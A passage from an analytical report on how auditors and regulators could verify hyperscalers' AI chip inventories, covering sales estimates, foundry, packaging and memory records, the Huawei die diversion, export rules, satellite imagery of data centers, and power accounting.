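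The stage at which chips are counted matters more when a company is growing quickly. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, indicated in early 2025 that it took about three months from buying a chip to earning money from it. Epoch AI estimates that this delay had fallen to about five weeks by the end of that year. Nobody has published a similar figure for Google. Broadcom shipped 800,000 TPUs in the three months to the end of September 2026. If Google's delays fell in the same range as CoreWeave's, between about 300,000 and 800,000 TPUs would have been delivered but not yet in use at the end of that period.

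Companies could remove much of this ambiguity by reporting chip counts at more than one stage. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, does so in its annual report. In 2025 it produced 127,673 chips and sold 117,436, a difference of 8%. These totals include small chips for other devices, so Epoch AI still had to estimate how many were AI accelerators for data centers.

### What has changed since the first estimates

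In 2024, outsiders could find Google's share of Broadcom's custom chip revenue by subtracting a single figure, which Meta had published. Broadcom now has several more customers. Shipments of TPUs to Google and Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta are all increasing, according to Constellation Research. Broadcom told investors in June 2026 that it expected to start shipping to two more customers late in the year, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

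Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion in AI chip revenue for the last quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, more than in all of 2025. If 65% of that comes from custom accelerators, as in 2025, an error of one percentage point in Google's share is worth about $141 million. At $12,000 per chip, that is nearly 12,000 Ironwoods, more than a full superpod.

In its most recent *Data Insights* estimate, from November 2026, Epoch AI put Broadcom's TPU shipments at roughly 800,000 chips for the third quarter of 2026. That figure covers all of Broadcom's TPU shipments, so it is not a count of Google's purchases. Epoch AI had estimated 780,000 for the same quarter of 2025. If that older estimate still holds, the number of chips hardly changed over the year while their computing power grew about two and a half times. A regulator that tracked only the number of chips would have missed nearly all of that growth.

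### What public data can bound

Public data gives an auditor a weak test of whether Google has declared all its TPUs. Broadcom's revenue includes every chip that Google buys from it, declared or not. If Google had declared 1 million TPUs for 2024, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate of 2.19 million, a regulator would have had good reason to ask for the invoices. But an omission of 10%, or about 219,000 chips, would have been too small to detect given the uncertainty about prices and the production mix.

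For Trainium2, the test no longer works. Epoch AI now relies mainly on Amazon's statement, which is probably the best way to estimate the total. But an auditor can't use that estimate to check Amazon, because that would compare the company's claim with itself. The two Rainier campuses set a minimum of about a million chips, and the packaging forecast gives some outside support for the total.

Epoch AI also models how many wafers and how much packaging capacity and memory AI chips use. The model takes the number of chips from Epoch's own sales estimates, so it can't confirm that those estimates are right, though it could show that a total is impossible.

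Adding up sales also overstates how many chips remain in use. Epoch AI does not subtract chips that companies have retired. Its January 2026 estimates show that Broadcom had shipped about 5.7 million TPUs since late 2022, including 1.1 million from before 2024. Google may have scrapped many of those older chips, but outsiders can't tell from public data whether a chip was scrapped or hidden.

A company's total capital spending provides only a loose check on estimates of its chip count. Google spent about $90 billion on capital investments in 2025, including $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs. The rest went to buildings, networks, other servers and Nvidia chips. Epoch AI found the total consistent with its estimates but too broad to determine any exact share. Amazon's total is even less helpful because it includes warehouses for its retail business.

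Outsiders can't tell from revenue where the chips went. Epoch AI assigned all TPUs through 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, which worked while each company was the only direct buyer. It planned to change this once Broadcom began selling TPUs to others. Nvidia's chips have many buyers, and Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 ranges from 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, even though Nvidia's total sales are among the best documented in the industry.

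Public data is scarcest for Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA, and Epoch AI leaves both out of its database. Meta said it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips, which could mean 200,000 or 900,000. Epoch AI thinks most were older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Meta's payments to Broadcom offer a rough check. The $987 million it paid in 2024 would have bought about 430,000 chips at $2,300 each, the estimated price of the cheapest TPU in Epoch AI's model. But Meta's chips may have cost more or less, and some of the money may have paid for other products. Meta's next large order is for one gigawatt of equipment, including networking, with deliveries from the second half of 2027, according to MarketBeat. Converting that into a number of chips would require knowing the power use of hardware that Meta has not yet installed.

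Microsoft has published even less. Marvell expects up to $11 billion in revenue from custom AI chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware notes that Marvell works on both Trainium and Maia, so Microsoft's orders can't be separated from the total. Estimates of Microsoft's spending on Nvidia chips are too uncertain to help. Epoch AI puts Microsoft at about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, a share it carried forward from analysts' estimates for the period through 2024. Its own calculation from capital spending gave about 18%. The difference was worth $3.9 billion over the nine months to October 2025. That would pay for nearly a million in-house chips at about $4,000 each, which is what SemiAnalysis estimates a Trainium2 costs Amazon.

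The only overall upper limit on the chips missing from Epoch AI's database is very high. Epoch AI believes that the designers it leaves out, including Microsoft, Meta, Intel and several startups, probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. The designers it covers have sold around 20 million H100-equivalents, so the others could account for up to about 2 million more. Epoch AI bases this judgement partly on "tacit knowledge", meaning that its researchers would expect to have heard about any larger programme.

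## What would foundry and purchase records add?

Outside researchers have to guess at prices and the production mix, but an auditor who could compel companies to hand over their records would not. TSMC knows how many TPUs it has packaged, and Broadcom knows how many it has delivered. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through this supply chain rather than hoping to detect secret data centers. Few companies make the chips, whereas developers may learn to spread one training run over many hard-to-find sites.

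### The records at each step

Factories and their customers already record each step, because they need the figures for billing and quality control.

| Step | Record | Who usually keeps it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making wafers | Wafer starts and shipments | Foundry | Wafers of each design |
| Testing dies | Test yields | Foundry or test company | Working dies per wafer |
| Supplying memory | Delivery notes | Memory maker | HBM stacks |
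| Packaging | Output and rejects | TSMC or another packager | Finished packages |
| Selling to the operator | Invoices | Design partner, such as Broadcom | Chips or modules |
| Crossing a border | Customs entries | Customs office and carrier | Quantity and value of goods |
| Building servers | Assembly records | Server maker, such as Wiwynn | Chips in each server or rack |
| Installing | Asset register | Hyperscaler | Equipment at each site |
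| Scrapping | Scrap certificates | Recycler or hyperscaler | Destroyed chips |

The hyperscaler controls only the asset register and perhaps the scrap certificates. To hide 10,000 chips with eight memory stacks each, it would need false figures from both the packager and the design partner. Even then, the memory makers' delivery notes would show 80,000 more stacks than the declared chips required.

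The auditor can check whether the asset register is complete by following each chip from the packager's output records to its invoice, server and entry in the register, which accountants call tracing. The auditor can also check whether the chips in the register exist by working back from each entry to the packager's records, which is called vouching. An entry with no matching package is either fictitious or a sign of a supplier that the auditor doesn't know about.

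Software can match three million records almost as easily as 300, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on a sample. But the packager may number the package, the design partner the module, and the assembler the server, so the records have to link these numbers. If the assembler doesn't record which modules went into which server, the auditor can compare totals but can't trace individual chips.

### The chip balance

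For any one model of chip, the records should satisfy a simple equation:

good chips made = installed + in stock + in transit + scrapped + transferred

Suppose suppliers have made 3 million good chips. The operator has installed 2.7 million, warehouses hold 150,000, carriers have 60,000, recyclers have destroyed 20,000 and customers have taken possession of 50,000. That adds up to 2.98 million, so 20,000 chips are missing, enough for two Ironwood superpods.

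The operator could make the totals agree by claiming to have scrapped those 20,000 as well. An operator can most easily hide missing chips by reporting them as scrapped or transferred, because it would then not be expected to show them to an inspector. The auditor would want serial numbers on the scrap certificates, a witness to the destruction, and confirmation from each new owner. Scher and colleagues would also ban salvaging parts from scrapped chips without permission.

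Stocks of finished chips can be large, and they may not appear in the operator's books. According to Epoch AI, Google and Amazon hold no finished-chip inventory because their manufacturing partners hold it for them. A count based on Nvidia's sales would have missed about 700,000 unsold H200 chips at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI.

Timing also matters when the auditor has only totals. Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before its sale, with a range of six to ten weeks. Broadcom's shipments of 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 average about 62,000 a week. At that rate, roughly 490,000 chips would be between the start of packaging and delivery, and a one-week error in the assumed delay would change that count by about 62,000. Serial numbers remove this problem because the auditor can look up where each chip is.

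The equation works best for a chip model that the auditor has tracked since its first wafer. If some chips were made before the records began, the auditor also needs an opening count of those chips.

### Why yield matters

An auditor who has only wafer records must estimate how many dies worked. This share is the yield. For a chip with one processor die, and ignoring losses in packaging:

good chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

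If a foundry makes 3.33 million dies and 90% of them work, it produces 3 million chips. If the true yield is 91%, it produces about 33,000 more. A one-point error in the yield could therefore leave enough chips uncounted to build more than three of the largest clusters that *A Narrow Path* would allow.

Real yields are usually lower, so an error of one percentage point in the yield means a larger error in the chip count. Epoch AI puts yields at 50 to 85% for dies on advanced processes, with the largest dies at the low end. At a yield of 60%, the foundry has to make 5 million dies to get 3 million chips, and a one-point error changes the count by 50,000 chips.

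Large dies also make the yield harder to predict. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, the yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, a process on which 70% of 137-square-millimeter phone chips work would produce only 12% working dies at 800 square millimeters. For a die of that size with a yield of 60%, overestimating the defect rate by a tenth would hide about three points of yield, or just under 150,000 chips on top of the 3 million.

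The foundry tests its dies, so it knows the yield much more accurately than this. The auditor worries that the foundry might report a yield of 89% instead of 90% and deliver the extra dies off the books. TSMC makes chips for many customers on the same process, so the auditor could check whether one customer's dies seem to fail unusually often, but a difference of one percentage point might be too small to stand out.

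An auditor who counts finished packages doesn't have to estimate the yield, because the packager has already discarded the bad dies.

Some packages also fail. Epoch AI estimates that 95 to 99% of packages succeed with the type of CoWoS that TSMC uses for TPUs and Trainium. At those rates, making 3 million good packages would also produce between 30,000 and 158,000 rejects. Some of these might still run with their faulty parts switched off, so the auditor needs the rejects' serial numbers and proof that they were destroyed too.

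### Packaging and memory as points of control

Another advantage of packaging records over wafer records is that they contain far fewer products other than AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic wafers. Phones and other products took most of the rest, and Apple alone probably used more wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometer processes than all four AI chip designers combined. Epoch AI's methodology page gives slightly lower shares, 87% for CoWoS and 10% for logic.

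An auditor looking for undeclared AI chips among the other customers' logic wafers would have to search about 3 million wafers. One percent of the world's advanced wafers, at 30 working dies each, would be enough for about a million dies. The four designers left only about 60,000 wafers of the CoWoS supply for everyone else, and some of that was probably idle capacity. Microsoft's and Meta's chips would be in this small remainder, since Epoch AI doesn't track them separately.

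TSMC's records would also settle disagreements between outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs used 81,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025. JP Morgan's figure is 96,000, but it covers everything TSMC packaged for Broadcom, which may include Meta's chips. TSMC's list of designs would show how much of the difference comes from each company's chips.

Memory deliveries provide a second count of chips. Suppose a packager reports 3 million good chips with eight memory stacks each and a yield of 98%. It should have used about 24.5 million stacks, with about 490,000 of them in failed packages. If it can't produce the failed packages, the missing stacks could have gone into another 61,000 chips.

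Even public data on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has picked up a real diversion. Epoch AI could not assign 36% of the HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024 to the four designers, and that share fell to 15% in the next quarter. The peak coincided with a rush by Chinese companies to buy HBM before American export controls took effect. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month between the controls' announcement and enforcement. Delivery notes would identify the buyers, which the unexplained share alone could not have done because it also includes unused supply, other designers' chips and errors in the estimates.

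Companies can also ship memory inside packages that nobody intends to use as chips. Patel and colleagues report that after the controls began, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with non-functional chips containing HBM. A count of packages would have included them as chips, so an auditor needs to know whether each package passed its final test.

Some AI chips need neither HBM nor CoWoS. Meta's first two generations of MTIA used LPDDR, a cheaper, slower kind of memory. For chips like these, the auditor would have to rely on wafer records, ordinary packaging records and the design partner's invoices.

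### The dies that reached Huawei

The best-known failure of this record chain happened at TSMC. In 2024, Huawei got around American export controls by buying roughly $500 million of wafers through a company called Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. The wafers held processor dies for Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators.

In March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, published an estimate from government officials of more than 2 million dies, which TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) describes. The best current estimate is from Patel and colleagues, who put the total at more than 2.9 million in September 2025. This is compatible with the earlier figure, which was a minimum. At two dies per chip, 2.9 million dies would be enough for 1.45 million of Huawei's 910C accelerators, before any losses in packaging.

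The size of the bill is too rough a check to show which estimate is closer. If a wafer cost about $10,000, $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers. About 80 dies of this size (665 square millimeters) fit on a wafer, so 2.9 million working dies would mean a yield of about 73%, and 2 million would mean 50%. Both yields are plausible.

The weak point in this case was identifying the real buyer, not counting TSMC's production. TSMC made the wafers for a paying customer that was acting for someone else. The wafers also left TSMC without being packaged there, so an auditor who counted only TSMC's finished packages would have missed all of these dies.

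An auditor who traced the dies forward through the records would probably have noticed a problem. Sophgo would have had to show where its dies were packaged, who supplied the memory and which servers the dies ended up in. A gap in those records would have shown the auditor that the dies were missing, though not that Huawei had them. Instead, the research firm TechInsights and TSMC discovered the scheme, and TSMC stopped the shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

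Hyperscalers can order from TSMC openly, so they have less need for a front company. But a hyperscaler that wanted to hide chips could order some through an affiliate or an unfamiliar design firm, so an auditor should ask the foundry about every customer that orders large dies, not only the partners the hyperscaler has named.

### Checks that foundries already have to make

American export rules now require foundries to make some of these checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) took effect in January of that year. It requires a foundry or packaging company that wants to export an advanced logic chip to presume that the chip is a restricted data-center chip.

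Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* describes how a company could overcome that presumption. An approved or authorized designer could attest that the chip's performance was below the limit, or the foundry could package the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, and verify its transistor count.

An approved packaging company could also vouch for the chip by attesting that the finished package contained fewer than 30 billion transistors, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. For packages without HBM, that limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

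A packager can estimate a chip's transistor count from the area of its dies and the process used to make them. Epoch AI gives a density of about 224 million transistors per square millimeter for one of TSMC's 3-nanometer processes. At that density, a die reaches 30 billion transistors at about 134 square millimeters, a sixth the size of the largest AI dies. A full-size accelerator is therefore unlikely to stay under 30 billion by accident, and the estimate requires no data from the chip.

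These checks would have made the Sophgo scheme harder, because a false description from the customer would no longer have been enough. But they may not have stopped similar schemes. In September 2025, eight months after the rule took effect, Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was still getting network switches from TSMC through shell companies.

The rule remains in force. In June 2026, two senators asked for stricter limits on foundries that make AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). The government's November 2026 rule on remote access narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption. The options now depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based, according to Morrison Foerster. The public can comment on the change until January 19, 2027.

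TSMC has reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers in response to U.S. export rules (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). Foundries can no longer rely on the specifications these customers give them.

An auditor of in-house chips could use the information that foundries collect under these rules, including who owns the designer and whether a package contains HBM. But the rules exist to stop restricted chips from reaching certain buyers and don't require anyone to add up the chips Google or Amazon has received.

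### Suppliers outside the auditor's reach

No American or Taiwanese regulator can compel records from SMIC, China's leading foundry. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could make 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 by the end of 2027. Huawei is also building its own factories, and China has its own memory maker, CXMT, and several large packaging companies. Together, these companies could form a supply chain whose records no outside auditor could demand.

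This hardly affects a domestic audit of the four American hyperscalers, since TSMC makes their chips. It matters more for a treaty that includes China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, but almost nine times the largest cluster that Aguirre's proposal would allow.

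Without records, outsiders have to infer Chinese production from shortages of parts, but the manufacturer can switch to different parts. In 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei could not make 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million, but half of them are a version that probably uses memory similar to LPDDR instead. Inspectors would need access to SMIC, CXMT and the packaging companies to replace such forecasts with a count. Even then, the Chinese government could order those companies to falsify their records.

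New packaging suppliers create a smaller gap, which the auditor can close. If Google sends millions of TPUs to Intel for packaging, as reports suggest, TSMC's CoWoS records will no longer cover them. But Intel would still need HBM, and outside China only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. The auditor could ask those three for every delivery address and investigate any that doesn't belong to a known packager. The foundry's records of where it sends unpackaged wafers would provide a second list.

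### What financial auditors already check

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are listed companies, so accounting firms already audit their books every year. For equipment, auditors typically compare a sample of purchases with invoices and payments, check that selected items exist, and review how quickly the company writes off their cost. They also test internal controls over financial records.

Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts are right in dollars, so their work doesn't produce a count of chips. They look for errors large enough to mislead investors, and a common rule of thumb sets that level at about 5% of pre-tax profit. For a company that earns $100 billion before tax, that is $5 billion, enough to buy more than 400,000 Ironwoods at $12,000 each. The 20,000 missing chips in the earlier example would have cost only $240 million.

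A company might also enter a rack of 64 TPUs in its asset register as one item, and its published accounts combine chips with servers and other equipment. Once the company has written off a chip's full cost, the chip has no value in the accounts, even if it is still in use. Because investors worry most about companies that exaggerate their assets, financial auditors put more effort into checking that recorded assets exist than into checking that all assets are recorded.

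Payments are the most useful part of this work for a chip audit. A hyperscaler that buys 20,000 undeclared chips still has to pay for them, and its bank keeps a separate record of the transfer. An auditor can start from all payments to Broadcom, Marvell, Alchip and MediaTek, ask for the invoice behind each one, and compare the number of chips invoiced with the number in the asset register.

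## What do electricity use and satellite images reveal about known sites?

Invoices show how many chips a company received, but not whether those chips are in a particular building or switched on. An auditor who knows where a data center is can learn some of this from outside. Chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, so a large site needs heavy equipment to bring power in and carry heat out, and most of that equipment is visible from above.

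### From cooling equipment to megawatts

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers project estimates the size of large AI sites. In July 2026 it covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the electricity that servers and networking equipment use. Cooling and other overhead make total power at these sites 20 to 50% higher.

To reach these figures, Epoch AI's researchers buy commercial satellite images and look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, according to its *Methodology*. Together, these features distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Cooling is the most useful of them because AI racks run so hot. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that one rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, against about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data center.

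With images that show details of 30 centimeters or smaller, the researchers can count the fans on each unit. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then estimates how much heat the unit can remove from the number and diameter of its fans and its floor area. The next step is a simple formula:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

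The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), which is within 1% of the roughly 212 MW implied by the water flow in a permit document, 144,480 gallons per minute. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW of IT power for each building at the site, so these towers could remove more than two and a half times as much heat as the servers produce. Operators may install spare cooling or plan for hotter chips later, so an auditor who relied on the towers alone could greatly overestimate how much hardware is inside.

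According to product specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be as much as double or as little as half what the model predicts. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had another reference value, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value. But the researchers had tuned the model on the same reference data, so it would probably be less accurate on a new site. They more cautiously estimate that 80% of IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 1,000 MW, that means a range of about 710 to 1,400 MW.

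Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because no building of that size could plausibly use so much power, but an error of 30% would not have looked odd.

The model also doesn't work for Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such buildings to become less practical as racks use more power, but Amazon is still making chips that suit them. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, expected most Trainium3 chips in 2026 to go into air-cooled racks, partly because Amazon can install those in older data centers that aren't ready for liquid cooling.

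Permits help fill such gaps. A data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application lists their number and capacity. Operators often buy enough generators to run the whole site, but sometimes far fewer, especially at the largest AI data centers. Permits also describe plans, which can change or run late, as Amazon's did at New Carlisle.

The best estimates combine several sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the researchers used six, including company statements, the cooling model and a calculation from the number of chips. Their estimates of each building's total power ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

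### From megawatts to chips

To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI divides the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the other equipment:

chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside an AI server. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the rest of the computing equipment in the building. For TPUs and Trainium, the researchers multiply the two into a single factor of 1.74, which they take from the specifications of an Nvidia GB200 rack. If Google's servers use less power on other parts than Nvidia's do, the formula underestimates the number of TPUs in the building.

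The researchers usually don't know which chips are in a building either. They assume that a company installs chips about three months after buying them, so they infer the type from what the company was buying shortly before the building opened. At Omaha, Epoch AI estimates that the first building, which opened around April 2024, has the computing power of 40,000 H100s, and that the third, which opened around June 2026, has the power of 111,000. Both have 79 MW of IT power, so the whole difference comes from the assumed mix of TPU generations. The opening dates are also estimates. An image from May 2026 showed that the third building needed only minor work, and the researchers assumed it would be running by the end of June.

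An auditor comparing these site estimates with sales estimates has to make sure the two are independent. Epoch AI's figures for chip ownership at Amazon and xAI rely partly on its analysis of their data centers. Epoch AI says it leaves those figures out when it uses ownership to estimate the chips at a site.

### Connection, capacity and consumption

Companies and journalists often describe a data center by a single figure in megawatts, which can mean any of three things. The grid connection is the most power the utility has agreed to deliver. Installed capacity is the most the equipment could use at once. Measured use is the amount that passed through the meter. A new site may have a 500 MW connection, 200 MW of installed servers and an average use of 120 MW.

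Satellite images and permits provide evidence about the first two. Measured use can be much lower than either, as Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) found in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*. They recorded the power draw of Nvidia H100 servers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado ten times a second while the servers trained, fine-tuned and ran AI models. They then used the recordings to simulate a year at a 10 MW data center with about 2,840 servers, or 11,360 chips, without counting cooling.

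The simulated site used 2.38 MW when 20% of its servers were busy on average, and 5.91 MW when 80% were. The number of chips was the same, so an observer who estimated it from average consumption alone could have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Even with every server working, the site never used more than about 7.3 MW, because the jobs rarely pushed the chips to their rated power. A simulated 1 MW site that answered users' requests peaked at 80% of its rating. Google's and Amazon's chips may behave differently, and nobody has published comparable measurements for a whole site of them.

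### Readings that utilities and regulators already hold

Utilities accurately meter the power that data centers take from the grid. These readings are valuable to an auditor because a separate company keeps them. Hyperscalers rarely disclose the figures, which they consider commercially sensitive, according to Vercellino and colleagues. Grid authorities can still see sudden changes in large loads. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, reported that after a fault on a Virginia power line in 2024, 1.5 gigawatts of data center demand dropped off the grid within 82 seconds.

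Local governments hold air, water and building permits, and many publish them online. Gas turbines require an air permit, so the permit can reveal that a site plans to generate its own power. Grid operators collect forecasts of new demand. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, reported announcements of new loads in 2024, many of them data centers. These records all concern how much power a site will be able to use, so learning its actual use requires meter readings.

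Since 2024 the European Union has required operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT capacity to report their annual electricity use to a European database, with a separate figure for IT equipment. Data centers that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The rule covers the hyperscalers' European sites, but it doesn't require a count of accelerators, and an annual total doesn't show growth within the year. A site that averages 100 MW for six months and 200 MW for the next six has the same total as one that uses a steady 150 MW.

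National totals are even less useful. American data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, but that figure comes from a model of the equipment in use, not from meter readings. Vercellino and colleagues cite a review of 258 estimates of data center energy use, which found that methods and results varied widely.

### Power accounting

An auditor with the meter readings can compare them with what the declared chips should use. This is power accounting, and the basic calculation is:

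chips = measured power × share reaching accelerators ÷ average draw per accelerator

An auditor measuring a site's power has to include any electricity the site generates itself. Microsoft is planning a campus of about 2 gigawatts in Pecos, Texas, that will initially run on a gas plant next door and connect to the regional grid later, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026). Until then, the local utility would have no reading for the site. The auditor would have to put a meter on the plant's output, and could check its readings against the gas supplier's deliveries.

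The share of a site's electricity that reaches the accelerators depends first on cooling. Operators report this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy use divided by that of its IT equipment. Google averaged 1.09 in 2025, so cooling and other overhead added 9% to the IT equipment's energy use. The average for data centers of at least 30 MW is 1.44, according to an Uptime Institute survey cited by Epoch AI. PUE rises on hot days, when the cooling equipment works harder. Some of the remaining power goes to storage, networking and ordinary processors. Using Epoch AI's factor of 1.74, about 53% of the electricity at the meter reaches the accelerators with Google's PUE, and about 40% with a PUE of 1.44.

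The auditor can use a power figure for the whole system to avoid separating the accelerators from the servers around them. Google's *Ironwood* (2025) puts a full superpod of 9,216 Ironwood chips at "nearly 10 MW", or just under 1.1 kilowatts per chip. Google doesn't specify whether this is a typical or a maximum figure, or whether it includes cooling.

The public evidence on Trainium3's power use is vaguer. Fierce Network's *AWS is developing a new high-power AI chip* reported that before the launch, Amazon's head of infrastructure, Prasad Kalyanaraman, indicated that the chip would use more than 1,000 watts. He gave no exact number, but said that chips need liquid cooling above 1,000 watts and that the next Trainium would need it, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AWS Trainium3 chips likely to consume 1kW of power*. Amazon later offered Trainium3 in air-cooled racks too, with similar power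 per chip, so his remark about cooling is a weak guide to the chip's actual power use.

The average draw also depends on how busy the chips are. The H100s that Vercellino and colleagues tested each used 696 watts under a stress test and 72.5 watts when idle, so nearly ten idle chips would use as much as one busy chip. Chips in a crate use no electricity, so electricity readings cannot reveal them.

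One meter reading can't determine how many chips of each type a mixed site has. If 100 MW reaches the accelerators, the site could have 100,000 chips that average 1,000 watts, 200,000 that average 500 watts, or some of each. The operator's list would give the mix, but the auditor is trying to check that list. Newer chips also do more computing with the same power. Google's TPU 8t delivers about twice as much computing per watt as Ironwood, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Google could therefore roughly double a site's computing capacity by replacing every Ironwood with 8t chips, without changing the site's electricity use.

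### A 1,000 MW site

Suppose a site uses an average of 1,000 MW, and each accelerator accounts for 1 kW, including its share of the servers and cooling. The site should then have a million accelerators. If the operator has declared 950,000, the remaining 5% of the power, or 50 MW, is enough for 50,000 undeclared chips. If these were Ironwoods, they would have the computing power of about 117,000 H100s.

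The auditor can't conclude that the 50,000 chips exist, because the declared chips would account for all of the electricity if they averaged 1.053 kilowatts instead of 1 kilowatt. Busier servers or a warm month could explain the extra 53 watts per chip.

A more detailed version of the example shows which inputs matter most. Suppose that the site contains only Ironwoods and has a PUE of 1.09, and that 95% of its IT power goes to AI systems. Suppose also that Google's figure of 1.085 kilowatts per chip is a maximum that excludes cooling, and that the chips draw 80% of that on average. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

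| Assumption | Estimated number of Ironwoods | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1,004,000 | |
| PUE is 1.2 instead of 1.09 | 912,000 | −92,000 |
| AI systems get 90% of IT power instead of 95% | 951,000 | −53,000 |
| Chips average 70% of maximum power instead of 80% | 1,147,000 | +143,000 |

The auditor could remove most of the first error by metering electricity to the data halls and the cooling equipment separately. The third error is harder to remove because the main evidence of how heavily the chips were used is the operator's own job logs. An operator with hidden chips could overstate the use of its declared chips.

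The auditor could get around this by controlling the workload during the measurement, for example by asking the operator to leave all declared chips idle for an hour. If the chips behaved like H100s and fell to about a tenth of their normal draw, the 950,000 declared chips in the first example would use 95 MW. The 50,000 hidden chips would add an obvious 50 MW if they kept working. But an operator that knew about the test could idle the hidden chips too, which would then add only about 5 MW.

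Electricity bills are therefore good evidence of a site's scale. An operator that declared 300,000 chips at this site would have to explain where most of the power was going. The bills can't confirm an exact inventory, and even a 5% error is far too large for most limits in treaty proposals.

### The dispute over Microsoft's chips

In August 2026, the Guardian tried this kind of calculation on all of Microsoft. It obtained internal company documents and reported on August 17 that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI accelerators installed as of mid-2026. Microsoft's data center capacity seemed to imply between about 4 million and 6.4 million, according to *Баланс не сходится* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews.

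Both estimates started from Microsoft's reports that it had added 5 gigawatts of capacity during its AI expansion, but they used different figures for its earlier capacity. The higher estimate used an internal presentation from 2024 that listed 5 gigawatts of installed capacity, for a total of 10. If all 10 gigawatts served AI, they would support about 6.4 million accelerators. The lower estimate used other evidence suggesting that Microsoft had only 1.23 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2024. That gives a total of 6.23 gigawatts, enough for about 4 million accelerators.

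Each estimate allows about 1.56 kilowatts per accelerator. At that rate, 2.2 million accelerators would need about 3.4 gigawatts, leaving 2.8 to 6.6 gigawatts of the assumed capacity without matching chips. The result depends heavily on the allowance. The H100, Microsoft's most common accelerator, is rated at 700 watts, and dividing 10 gigawatts by that number alone would give more than 14 million chips.

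The documents also showed that Microsoft had installed less than half of the roughly one million Blackwell chips that Nvidia's public statements suggested it should have. Sources inside the company told the newspaper that its total number of AI chips had hardly changed over the past year.

Microsoft called the estimates inaccurate but did not identify the error. A spokesperson said that the company uses many kinds of chips, including its own and those from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and that the newspaper had drawn false conclusions from incorrect assumptions. It is fair to object that a calculation should not use one power figure for such different chips. But dividing 6.23 gigawatts among 2.2 million accelerators gives about 2.8 kilowatts each, far more than an H100 needs even with generous overhead.

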